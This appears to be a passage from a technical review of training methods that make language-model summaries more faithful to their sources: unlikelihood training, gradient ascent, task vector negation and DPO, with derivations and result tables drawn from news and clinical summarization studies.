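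The tags may limit the damage, because the model learns the penalized sentences with the "no" vector and writes with the "yes" vector. Without these vectors, ROUGE-L was 0.1 to 0.6 points lower in all four languages. Nobody rated these summaries by hand, but according to INFUSE, removing the vectors made them more faithful in French and German and less faithful in Chinese and Czech. The penalty therefore seems to account for most of the faithfulness gain, while the vectors help the model keep content. The test does not fully separate the two effects, since the description mentions removing only the vectors and not the passage markers.

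The best evidence for the combined method may be a test on unfamiliar text. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini trained models only on English Wikipedia and had them summarize French, German and Czech news articles in English. The combined method raised UniEval scores by 6.7 to 8.6 points over ordinary training, compared with 2.3 to 4.1 for masking, and raised ROUGE-L slightly.

Copying could still explain part of the gains. In English-only tests of removal, dropping 40% of the training pairs instead of 10% raised the INFUSE score from 47.7 to 55.4, but the share of word pairs in the summaries that did not appear in the article fell from 49% to 43%. There are no such figures for masking or the combined method. The combined method may also have produced less informative summaries. For an article on the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, its summary gave only the country, location and capital. The summary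 from masking also included the date the canton was created and a list of its neighbors, while the one from removal placed it in "the state of Saxony".

### Whether penalizing common tokens destabilizes training

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that unlikelihood training is "catastrophic" for tokens that a model predicts confidently, such as punctuation and spaces. The loss, −log(1 − *p*), grows without limit as the token's probability *p* approaches 1, which they argue causes "gradient explosions".

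The loss does explode, but the gradient does not. Its value on the token's own score is *p*, which never exceeds 1, and Pei and colleagues derive the same result in their appendix. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) accepts this bound and places the instability in the other tokens, whose gradients contain the factor p / (1 − p). At p = 0.99 that factor is 99. But it multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to only 0.01, so their combined push is 0.99. In general the combined push on the other tokens is exactly *p*. Ordinary training can push just as hard when it meets a very improbable token. (A program can still fail if it rounds 1 − p to zero before taking the logarithm.)

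The objection is right about where the penalty falls. A wrongly labeled comma with a probability of 0.99 receives about 50 times the push on "protests" at 0.02. How much harm this does depends on how often such tokens have labels and on what pushes them back up. Suppose a share *f* of the commas in similar contexts have wrong labels and the rest get the ordinary loss. With α = 1, the two pushes balance when

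(1 − f)(1 − p) = f p, which gives p = 1 − f.

If 10% of the commas are mislabeled, their probability settles at about 0.9, which would rarely change what the model writes. Pei and colleagues trained models to avoid flawed mathematical reasoning without an ordinary loss on correct text to counteract the penalty. Instead, they used a separate term to keep the model close to its starting point. When they removed that term, training collapsed at around step 120, even though they had already replaced the standard penalty with one whose gradient vanishes as *p* approaches 1. This suggests that having nothing to counteract the penalty was a bigger problem than the size of its gradient.

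Their replacement multiplies the penalty by a gate, which is above zero only if an instruction to reason badly makes the token more probable. The loss becomes G / (2 − p), where *G* is the gate, and its gradient is

G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)².

This protects commas, but it would also protect confident hallucinations. In the MUFASSA example, the unsupported first name "Kezia" had a probability of 0.924, and it would receive a push of at most 0.06 instead of 0.92.

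## Span labels written by a language model, 2025

Most of the methods described so far label errors in reference summaries, which were the best training targets available until large language models could summarize from an instruction alone. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers rated the faithfulness of summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles and 100 XSum articles on a scale from 0 to 1. XSum's references averaged 0.37. PEGASUS, which was trained on such references, averaged 0.57, and the best model working from an instruction alone, a version of GPT-3, averaged 0.97. On CNN/DM, the references averaged 0.84 and the same GPT-3 model averaged 0.99. When the prompt included five XSum references as examples, that model's XSum score fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

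In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), people also overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models trained on the standard datasets. The labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DM article to its reference summary.

Researchers therefore began to label model-written summaries. These labels mark errors that models make, unlike the artificial errors that had failed as training data for detectors on XSum. They also suit unlikelihood training, which penalizes probable tokens most, because a model that nearly always writes its most probable token must have assigned a fairly high probability to its errors.

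### How GPT-4o labeled the summaries

In October 2025, Huang, Yan and colleagues tested this approach in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They had four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarize articles from CNN/DM and XSum and chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. They prompted the models to stay as consistent with the source as possible.

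OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each summary with its source, wrote out its reasoning and listed the unsupported spans word for word. The prompt included two worked examples. One used a news report about a collision between an airliner and a helicopter that killed all 67 people on board. The summary gave the death toll as 76, and the example answer marked only the number in that statement. It also marked a clause saying that all the wreckage would be recovered within a day, because the article said the work was expected to take several days.

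A summary counted as faithful if GPT-4o marked nothing in it. This produced 111,897 training samples, of which 64,219 were faithful and 47,678 unfaithful. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of summaries that were unfaithful, and the second is the share of tokens that GPT-4o marked within those summaries.

| Model | CNN/DM | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64%, 14.1% | 83%, 42.6% | 70%, 19.8% |
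| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55%, 10.6% | 52%, 30.0% | 56%, 15.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22%, 9.8% | 30%, 25.5% | 39%, 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17%, 8.0% | 30%, 22.9% | 25%, 11.6% |

The larger models wrote unfaithful summaries much less often, and those summaries contained fewer marked tokens. However, these rates may be based on different documents for each model. The dataset has 7,565 CNN/DM summaries by the smallest model and 14,857 by the largest, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The smallest model also may not have improved on the old references. GPT-4o judged 70% of the smallest model's XSum summaries unfaithful, while the crowd workers' average of 0.37 implies that about 63% of XSum's references were unfaithful, though GPT-4o and the workers may have applied different standards.

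The second figures are a good reason to use span labels. In an unfaithful news summary by Llama 3.1 8B, around nine in ten tokens were unmarked, so labeling the whole summary unfaithful would mislabel a lot of supported text.

Huang and colleagues then trained the same four models for one pass over the data. They seem to have pooled the summaries from all four, in which case each model learned mostly from text that other models wrote. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices (4% to 7.8% of the parameters here). They compared unlikelihood training, gradient ascent and task vector negation with a baseline of ordinary training on only the faithful summaries.

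### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on labeled tokens, so that training makes them less probable. A weight ε between 0 and 1 sets the balance between unfaithful and faithful summaries:

L = −(1 − ε) Σ log pₜ (every token of a faithful summary)

L = ε Σ log pₜ (labeled tokens of an unfaithful summary).

For unlikelihood training, the second line becomes −ε Σ log(1 − pₜ). Neither method trains on the unlabeled tokens of an unfaithful summary. Loss masking would have trained on them, but the paper does not compare either method with it.

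The push on a labeled token's raw score *z* follows from the same steps as for unlikelihood training, except that the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's probability *p* is now 1/p:

∂/∂z [log p] = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Training therefore lowers the score with a strength of 1 − p (before multiplying by ε), compared with *p* for unlikelihood training.

| Probability of the labeled token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood training |
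|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the model gives an error a probability of 0.6, it is likely to write the error, and unlikelihood training corrects it more strongly than gradient ascent does. At 0.01 the error is already rare, but gradient ascent pushes against it 99 times as hard as unlikelihood training does, and more than twice as hard as it did at 0.6. *CE-U* (2025), a paper on making models forget chosen text, derives the same gradient for gradient ascent and treats it as a defect.

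The push to lower the probability of labeled tokens never weakens because the loss has no lower limit. Suppose a summary has three labeled tokens, each with a probability of 0.01. Lowering each probability to one in a million would reduce the loss by 27.6 (leaving out the weights), about as much as raising 40 faithful tokens from a probability of 0.5 to 1. The model can therefore reduce its total loss while its ordinary writing gets much worse. With unlikelihood training, the same change to the three tokens would reduce the loss by only 0.03.

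In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a model forget biographies of invented authors. The model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They explain that each step can move the model by a constant amount, even after it has forgotten the text.

In a simplified case, each step lowers a token's raw score by exactly the push, all other scores stay fixed, and the token's probability starts at 0.6. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered the score by nearly 1,000 and unlikelihood training by about 7. A real model calculates all its scores from shared weights, so a very large change for one token would disturb many others.

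Huang and colleagues also included ordinary training on good text, but this does not reliably prevent the damage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models still produced gibberish when the loss included a term that rewards readable output.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced the damage to the factor 1/p in the gradient, which gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already unlearned. To counteract this, they multiplied each token's loss by a power of the token's probability, which greatly reduced the harm to other text. If that power is 1 and the program treats the weight as a constant, the push becomes p(1 − p), which fades as the token becomes less likely. Unlikelihood training already has this property. *CALIBURN* (2026), a newer unlearning method, also penalizes tokens more when the model is confident in them and less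 when it has already suppressed them.

In the summarization experiments, gradient ascent helped only at very small weights, such as ε = 0.01. Larger weights made the summaries worse and eventually left the model unable to write coherent text, whereas unlikelihood training still improved the scores at ε = 0.7. At ε = 0.01, gradient ascent pushes against a token with a probability of 0.6 with a strength of only 0.004. Unlikelihood training at its main setting, ε = 0.5, pushes against the same token with a strength of 0.3, which is 75 times as large. A weight small enough to keep gradient ascent from damaging the model is therefore too small to correct errors to which the model assigns a high probability.

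### Task vector negation

The third method changes the weights directly. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before training on a task:

τ = θ_after − θ_before.

Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the original weights should make the model worse at the task, which is useful if the task is undesirable. After GPT-2 Large was trained on toxic internet comments, subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on the same comments removed all the toxic outputs but raised perplexity above 10 billion.

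Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *CaPE*, had already used similar arithmetic for summarization. They started with a BART model trained on all the references in a dataset. They trained one copy further on the cleanest references and another on the noisiest, and then added a multiple of the difference to the first model:

θ = θ_base + α (θ_clean − θ_noisy).

They sorted the references with whole-summary labels, based on either Goyal and Durrett's arc detector or the share of names that appear in the article. With the best combination, the share of summaries without an arc error rose from 34.8% to 40.6% on XSum and from 75.0% to 83.0% on CNN/DM. These gains may be overstated because the same detector helped choose the references. People who compared summaries of 100 XSum articles found the new model's summary more factual for 19 and less factual for 14, a difference that could easily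 be due to chance. On CNN/DM, the counts were 6 and 2.

Huang and colleagues start from the original model θ₀ and use two task vectors, one from training on faithful summaries and one from training on unfaithful ones:

θ = θ₀ + (1 − ε) τ_faithful − ε τ_unfaithful.

Rearranging the terms gives

θ = (θ₀ + τ_faithful) − ε (τ_faithful + τ_unfaithful).

The first bracket is the baseline model, trained on faithful summaries only. The method subtracts a fraction of both vectors from this baseline, including what the model learns from both kinds of summary, such as the usual format. This shared part keeps a weight of 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 at the main setting of ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.5. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, so the model starts to lose skills it had before training. In *CaPE*, the shared part cancels at every value of α, and θ_base keeps what it learned from the full dataset.

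This may explain why the method tolerated moderate values of ε but got worse at large ones on every model except SmolLM2. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar limit in image classifiers, using task vectors transferred from other models. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At a strength of 1, it fell by 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Above 1, accuracy fell as fast on the control tasks as on the unwanted one.

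The rearranged formula also suggests that any gains might come partly from undoing some of the training, if a larger model already summarized better than its mixed training data. Test scores for the original models would help check this, but the paper gives none.

Task vector negation seems to use the span labels only to sort summaries into faithful and unfaithful. Its formula has no term for labeled tokens, and the paper mentions only training on whole summaries. If so, its results are evidence for whole-summary labels, and they weaken the paper's conclusion that the gains come from span labels. The paper does not include a direct test, which would apply the unlikelihood penalty to every token of the unfaithful summaries and compare the result with penalizing only the labeled spans.

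### Gains over training on faithful summaries

In the main measure, G-Eval, GPT-4o reasons step by step and then rates a summary's consistency with its source from 1 to 5. GPT-4o also wrote the labels, so any mistakes it makes repeatedly could affect both the training and the scores. The table gives all three measures for Llama 3.1 8B on SAMSum, and higher is better on each.

| Measure | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
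|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |
| AlignScore | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| BARTScore | −3.143 | −3.158 | −3.198 | −3.213 |

The baseline was 0.419 points below a perfect G-Eval score. Gradient ascent closed about 14% of that gap, unlikelihood training 40% and task vector negation 43%. If ratings of individual summaries vary by about 0.8 points, the difference between two averages over the 819 test conversations has a sampling error of about 0.04 points. The two larger gains are well above that, but the 0.011-point difference between them is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing ε, so the chosen settings may be slightly overfitted to the test summaries.

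The abstract ranks unlikelihood training first, while the discussion of SAMSum says that task vector negation did better on the larger models. The G-Eval scores for all three datasets mostly support the abstract:

| Dataset | Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | Llama 3.2 1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
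| SAMSum | SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| SAMSum | OLMo 2 7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| SAMSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |
| CNN/DM | Llama 3.2 1B | 4.139 | 4.171 | 4.306 | 4.084 |
| CNN/DM | SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.292 | 4.309 | 4.455 | 4.443 |
| CNN/DM | OLMo 2 7B | 4.641 | 4.693 | 4.767 | 4.709 |
| CNN/DM | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.733 | 4.737 | 4.796 | 4.785 |
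| XSum | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.875 | 3.838 | 4.100 | 3.741 |
| XSum | SmolLM2 1.7B | 3.993 | 4.031 | 4.237 | 4.089 |
| XSum | OLMo 2 7B | 4.379 | 4.424 | 4.601 | 4.545 |
| XSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.585 | 4.632 | 4.702 | 4.686 |

Unlikelihood training scored highest in 10 of the 12 rows, with an average gain over the baseline of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for task vector negation and 0.03 for gradient ascent. Task vector negation scored highest only for the two larger models on SAMSum.

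AlignScore ranks the two methods differently for the larger models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Task vector negation scored higher than unlikelihood training in five of their six comparisons, while unlikelihood training scored higher in all six for the smaller models. Unlikelihood training is therefore the safer choice for small models, but which method looks better for the larger ones depends on the measure.

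In Huang and colleagues' tables, task vector negation lowered the smallest model's G-Eval score on all three datasets, and gradient ascent lowered it on XSum, although they write that all the methods improved on the baseline for every model. A 1B model probably gains more from ordinary training on good summaries than a larger one does, so subtracting part of that training would harm it more.

The baseline is trained on faithful summaries alone, which is a form of filtering, so these gains measure what penalties add to filtered data. The paper leaves a comparison with preference training such as DPO for future work.

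### The contradictory BARTScore

On SAMSum, BARTScore ranked the versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the opposite order from G-Eval, with the baseline best and task vector negation worst. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses a pretrained BART model to calculate how probable one text is given another. For faithfulness, it uses the probability of the summary given the document. Huang and colleagues instead describe the probability of the document given the summary.

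They suspect that BARTScore fell because their methods train models to lower token probabilities, and they draw no conclusions from the drop. But a separate BART model calculates the score, so lower probabilities in the summarizer can affect it only by changing the text of the summaries. The explanation also fits unlikelihood training badly, since that method lowers the probability of labeled tokens too, yet raised BARTScore in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Gradient ascent raised it in 6 and lowered it in 5, and task vector negation lowered it in at least 11.

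If the paper describes its calculation correctly, these drops might mean that the summaries lost content, because a conversation is harder to predict from a summary that leaves out half of it. Unusual wording could also lower the score. The largest drop, from −3.200 to −3.395, was for OLMo 2 on SAMSum, where task vector negation also achieved its largest G-Eval gain.

### Coverage, length and fluency

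A measure of coverage would help to separate these explanations, but the paper has none. It also does not measure fluency, length or copying, and nobody rated the summaries by hand. The appendix contains the prompts and the same three scores for CNN/DM and XSum. The only information about fluency is the remark that high weights destroyed coherent text under gradient ascent.

Length is a particular concern for task vector negation. In *CaPE*, models whose noisy references were longer than average tended to write shorter summaries after the subtraction. Longer summaries have more room for errors, so the unfaithful summaries in the 2025 dataset may well have been longer than the faithful ones. If so, subtracting their vector could have raised the faithfulness scores just by shortening the output. *CaPE* limited the loss of content by choosing α so that ROUGE-1 and the share of the reference's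 names that appear in the summary fell by no more than 1% on validation data.

Copying could also have increased. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) applied task vector negation to chatbots that answer from a supplied document. On customer service conversations, negation cut the share of replies that a detector flagged as hallucinated from 6.2% to 2.5%, but a measure of copied passages rose from 1.73 to 2.80. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, both numbers fell.

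They then developed a version that changes each weight according to its estimated importance. Adding it to a model trained with tags raised the share of Wikipedia replies that people judged fully supported from 85.5% to 96.8%, compared with 88.8% for plain negation. The average paraphrasing rating, where 1 means substantial copying and 2 means real rewording, was 1.12 with tags alone, 1.16 with plain negation and 1.08 with the weighted version.

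Huang and colleagues print every method's summary for only one example, which illustrates the problem with coverage. Pam asks Robert to fetch balloons for Tom's birthday from a store in the city centre because she has no time after shopping, cooking and cleaning. Robert agrees and asks her to text him the address. The baseline summary includes her reasons but ends with the false statement that "Robert agreed to help by providing the address of the store." The summaries from gradient ascent and unlikelihood training correctly state that he requested the address, but both leave out why Pam needed help. They have 30 and 37 words, compared with 45 for the baseline. The 39-word summary from task vector negation wrongly lists the shopping, cooking and cleaning among the things Pam wanted Robert to do, and wrongly states that she gave him the address.

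## Preference pairs built from detected hallucinations, 2024 to 2026

A preference pair puts a better summary of a document beside a worse one. Training on it makes the errors in the worse summary less probable and shows the model what to write instead, while a penalty on labeled spans does only the first. Most research on building these pairs from hallucinations has used hospital notes, where an invented dose or diagnosis can hurt someone and expert labels are expensive.

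### Cleaning 100 medical references by hand

An alternative to building pairs is to repair the reference summaries. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used records from a Boston hospital. Each source document was the part of a patient's record that describes the stay for other doctors, and the reference summary was the doctor's written instructions to the patient. Two sixth-year medical students spent about 36 hours each labeling 100 references and found 286 hallucinated spans. Many of these were probably true, since the doctors knew things that this part of the record left out.

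The researchers then removed or replaced the labeled spans by hand and trained Llama 2 70B on either the 100 original references or the 100 cleaned ones. The students labeled each model's summaries of 20 other notes in shuffled order so they could not tell which model had written them. Cleaning the references cut hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The number of missing key facts (from 3.77 to 3.73) and the length (from 98 to 96 words) barely changed, but unexplained medical terms rose from 1.05 to 1.68 per summary.

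The test used only 20 notes, and the number of hallucinations varied so much between summaries that the drop of 1.05 has a sampling error of about 0.7, treating the two sets as independent. GPT-4 also made fewer errors when the five examples in its prompt were cleaned references (0.40 per summary, versus 0.70 with the original ones), but it did about as well with no examples (0.45).

### Direct preference optimization

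Cleaning gives the model a better target, but it throws away the hallucinated version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on both. Earlier preference training had two stages. Researchers first trained a reward model to predict which of two texts people would choose, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward without letting the language model drift far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the exact solution to the second stage satisfies

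reward(x, y) = β [log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)] + C(x).

Here *p* is the trained model, *p_ref* is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training discourages drift. The term *C(x)* depends only on the document. In the usual model of human choice, the probability that people prefer one summary to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). *C(x)* cancels in that difference, so no separate reward model is needed. If *y⁺* is the preferred summary, *y⁻* is the rejected one, and r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x), the loss is

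L_DPO = − log σ( β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] ).

Training raises the log-probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of

β × σ( β [r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)] ).

At the start of training, both values of *r* are zero, so the σ term is 0.5. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.12 once the odds of the preferred summary over the rejected one are 55 times their starting value. Gradient ascent has no term that shrinks in this way, and Rafailov and colleagues found that their method without the σ term could make the model degenerate.

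### Why the two summaries should be nearly identical

Suppose the rejected text is the library summary and the preferred text is the same sentence without "despite street protests". The first 16 tokens, from "Millbrook" to "yearly", are the same in both texts and follow the same context, so their log-probabilities are equal and cancel in r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The difference then depends only on the full stop after "yearly" in the preferred text and on "despite street protests" with its full stop in the rejected text.

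After "yearly", the preferred summary raises the raw score of the full stop by one minus its probability and lowers the score of every other token by that token's probability. The rejected summary does the reverse for "despite". Before multiplying by the weight above, the two add up to +1 for the full stop, −1 for "despite" and zero for every other token. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, DPO raises only the score of the preferred summary's token.

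If the edit comes earlier in the sentence, the tokens after it have slightly different contexts, so their contributions cancel only approximately. If the two summaries were written separately, hardly anything cancels. DPO then pushes up every token of the preferred summary and pushes down every token of the rejected one, so the model also learns from differences in length, tone and word choice.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on general tasks. GPT-4 Turbo either lightly revised 32,000 answers by Llama 3 8B or wrote new answers to the same prompts, and its version was always the preferred one. On a set of hard questions, the best saved version of the model after DPO scored 5.0 points below the starting model when trained on the new answers and 0.55 points above it when trained on the revisions. A different loss,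 which separately raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, lost 1.70 points with the new answers and gained 7.65 with the revisions. The revisions gave better results than the new answers under both losses, but DPO gained much less from them.

One likely reason is that DPO controls only the gap between the two texts' probabilities. In the library pair, the loss doesn't keep the 16 shared tokens probable, so both summaries can become less probable while the gap grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained the small model OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more probable. Their analysis found that the preferred text tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two texts more similarly, so lightly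 edited pairs may be especially prone to this problem. In February 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposed changes to the loss as a remedy.

### Synthetic edits in place of experts

Researchers had trained models on pairs of clinical summaries before the cleaning study. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used ChatGPT to add hallucinations to reference summaries, then used DPO to train models to prefer the originals. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the kind of edits a clinician might make. The GPT models either made a reference summary worse to produce the rejected summary in a pair, or corrected a small model's summary to produce the preferred one. In both cases, they first wrote a list of instructions to add or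 omit something, then applied them.

They compared DPO with SALT, a method from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) that lines up the two summaries and treats changed tokens separately:

The SALT loss raises the probability of tokens that appear in both summaries or only in the preferred summary y⁺, and lowers the probability of tokens that appear only in the rejected summary y⁻, with a separate weight for each group: L_SALT = − α₁ Σ log p (shared tokens) − α₂ Σ log p (tokens only in y⁺) − α₃ Σ log(1 − p) (tokens only in y⁻).

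This is ordinary training on good text plus the unlikelihood penalty on the changed words. The formula printed in *SYNFAC-EDIT* has the opposite sign on the last term, which would make errors more probable and is presumably a misprint. Mishra and colleagues preferred SALT for small edits because DPO both rewards and penalizes the tokens the two summaries share. The two effects mostly cancel, so they should do little harm, but SALT has the advantage of keeping the shared tokens probable.

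The table gives results for models trained on 5,000 hospital notes paired with reference summaries that GPT-4 had damaged. UMLS-F1 compares the medical terms in a summary with those in the reference, and G-Eval is GPT-4's rating of factual accuracy. The last column shows how two medical students chose between each model's summaries and those of a model trained the ordinary way.

| Model | Training | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | G-Eval | Preferred to ordinary |
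|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2 | SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 | 6.82 | 74% |

With 50 summaries, a preference rate has a sampling error of about seven points, so chance could explain the 60% for Llama 2 with DPO, but not the other three rates. GPT-3.5's edits changed much more of each summary than GPT-4's and produced smaller gains on the automatic measures. This is consistent with the argument for keeping the differences between paired summaries small, but GPT-4 was also better at introducing the requested errors, which may also explain its larger gains.

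It is less clear that the models learned to hallucinate less. One doctor and two medical students checked the edit instructions for ten examples. They judged that 72% of GPT-4's instructions to omit something produced a hallucination, but only 35% of its instructions to add something did. An omission isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, so many of the rejected summaries were probably just incomplete. DPO would then have trained the models for coverage as much as faithfulness. UMLS-F1 has the same weakness as ROUGE when the references contain hallucinations.

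Pairs made by correcting a small model's summaries gave mixed results. The medical raters preferred GPT-4's corrected version to the original only 27% of the time. Even so, after GPT-2 was trained on these pairs, the students preferred its summaries to those from ordinary training in 72% of cases with DPO and 74% with SALT. Llama 2 did far worse after training on the pairs than after ordinary training. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a small model's errors were too simple for a larger model to learn much from them.

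Preference pairs can also be built without edits. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) built them from a model's own summaries, without human preferences, and raised AlignScore by up to 3.28 points over ordinary training. Ordinary training on only the preferred summaries brought no significant gain, so the contrast with the rejected ones seems to matter.

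### Detecting, revising and training

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, May 2026) also builds pairs by correcting summaries, but the drafts come from the model being trained, and a detector marks the errors. Llama 3.1 8B summarizes a note, and the detector tags the spans it classifies as unsupported. The same model then receives the note and the tagged draft, and corrects or removes each tagged span, or keeps it if it turns out to be accurate. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing or the cycle reaches a fixed limit. DPO then trains the model on pairs in which the revision is the preferred summary and the first draft is the rejected one. After training, the model writes its summary in one pass, without the detector.

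They tried two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the note and the summary to a standard vocabulary and flags terms without a match. The other, called MedAlign here, is a language model instructed to label errors. MedCat produced the better pairs, although its F1 against Hegselmann and colleagues' labels had been only 0.058.

The test used those researchers' benchmark and labeling rules. Two clinicians independently labeled each summary and settled their disagreements, and two scored its quality from 1 to 5. The clinicians did not know which model had written a summary. The paper doesn't give the number of test notes, but the benchmark has 20, and the average quality scores are all consistent with two people each scoring 20 summaries.

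| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported | Contradicted | All | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary training on references | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revision, no detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.08 | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
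| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

DPO roughly halved the number of hallucinations, from 29 to 15, while ordinary training on the clinicians' references nearly doubled it. If there were 20 summaries, the model trained on references averaged 2.85 hallucinations per summary, close to the average of 2.86 in the references that Hegselmann and colleagues labeled. The model seems to have learned to make unsupported statements at about the same rate as the clinicians.

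The improvement from DPO is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If hallucinations occurred independently, the difference of 14 would have a sampling error of about 6.6. In the 2024 study, the hallucinations were clustered in particular summaries, so the real error is larger. The paper reports DPO results only for the better detector and doesn't give the number of training pairs.

Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. Unsupported conditions fell from 8 to 3, locations from 4 to 2, and dates or durations from 3 to 1. Oddly, the trained model made far fewer additions but many more contradictions than revision with MedCat, the procedure that produced the preferred summaries, which left 24 additions and only one contradiction on the test notes.

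DPO can push a model further than its examples because it widens the difference between the two summaries instead of copying the better one. A model that learns to leave out symptoms and follow-up plans the note doesn't mention would avoid many additions in any summary. No similar rule prevents contradictions, because avoiding them requires reading each note correctly. That would be a serious limit if stronger models' errors are mostly misreadings of their sources, as *HALoGEN* found. However, the whole test had only eight contradictions, so this explanation of the results is plausible but not established.

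Coverage did not fall, as relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90. Under the 2024 rating rules, raters mark the key facts before scoring relevance, and a score of 4 means that one key fact is missing. The detector probably contributed little to the increase, because the revision prompt also told the model to add important facts missing from the draft. Revision without a detector raised relevance even more, to 4.20, and left 31 hallucinations.

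The pairs therefore differed in more than the labeled spans. The prompt also included an instruction to prefer the note's exact terms, which would encourage copying. The paper does not report copying, summary length, or the amount of medical jargon, which matters in a summary written for patients. Revision with MedCat had raised fluency to 4.58, but the model's fluency stayed at 4.05, so the model did not learn everything that made the preferred summaries better.

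The evidence for two smaller models is weaker because only one clinician labeled their summaries and language models judged the quality. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B, but the second difference is too small to show an improvement. A single annotator tends to miss some errors, so these counts are not comparable with those for the 8B model.

### Model size and the quality of the rejected summary

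*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used artificial errors, which made the pairs easier to vary. The preferred text was a reference summary. To make the rejected text, a program replaced names, dates and numbers with similar but false ones. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrased some sentences, adding unsupported details.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and had GPT-4o split each summary into statements and check them against the source. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that the source supports. GPT-4o also rated completeness from 1 to 5.

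| Model size | Faithfulness: untrained | Ordinary training | DPO | Completeness: untrained | Ordinary training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
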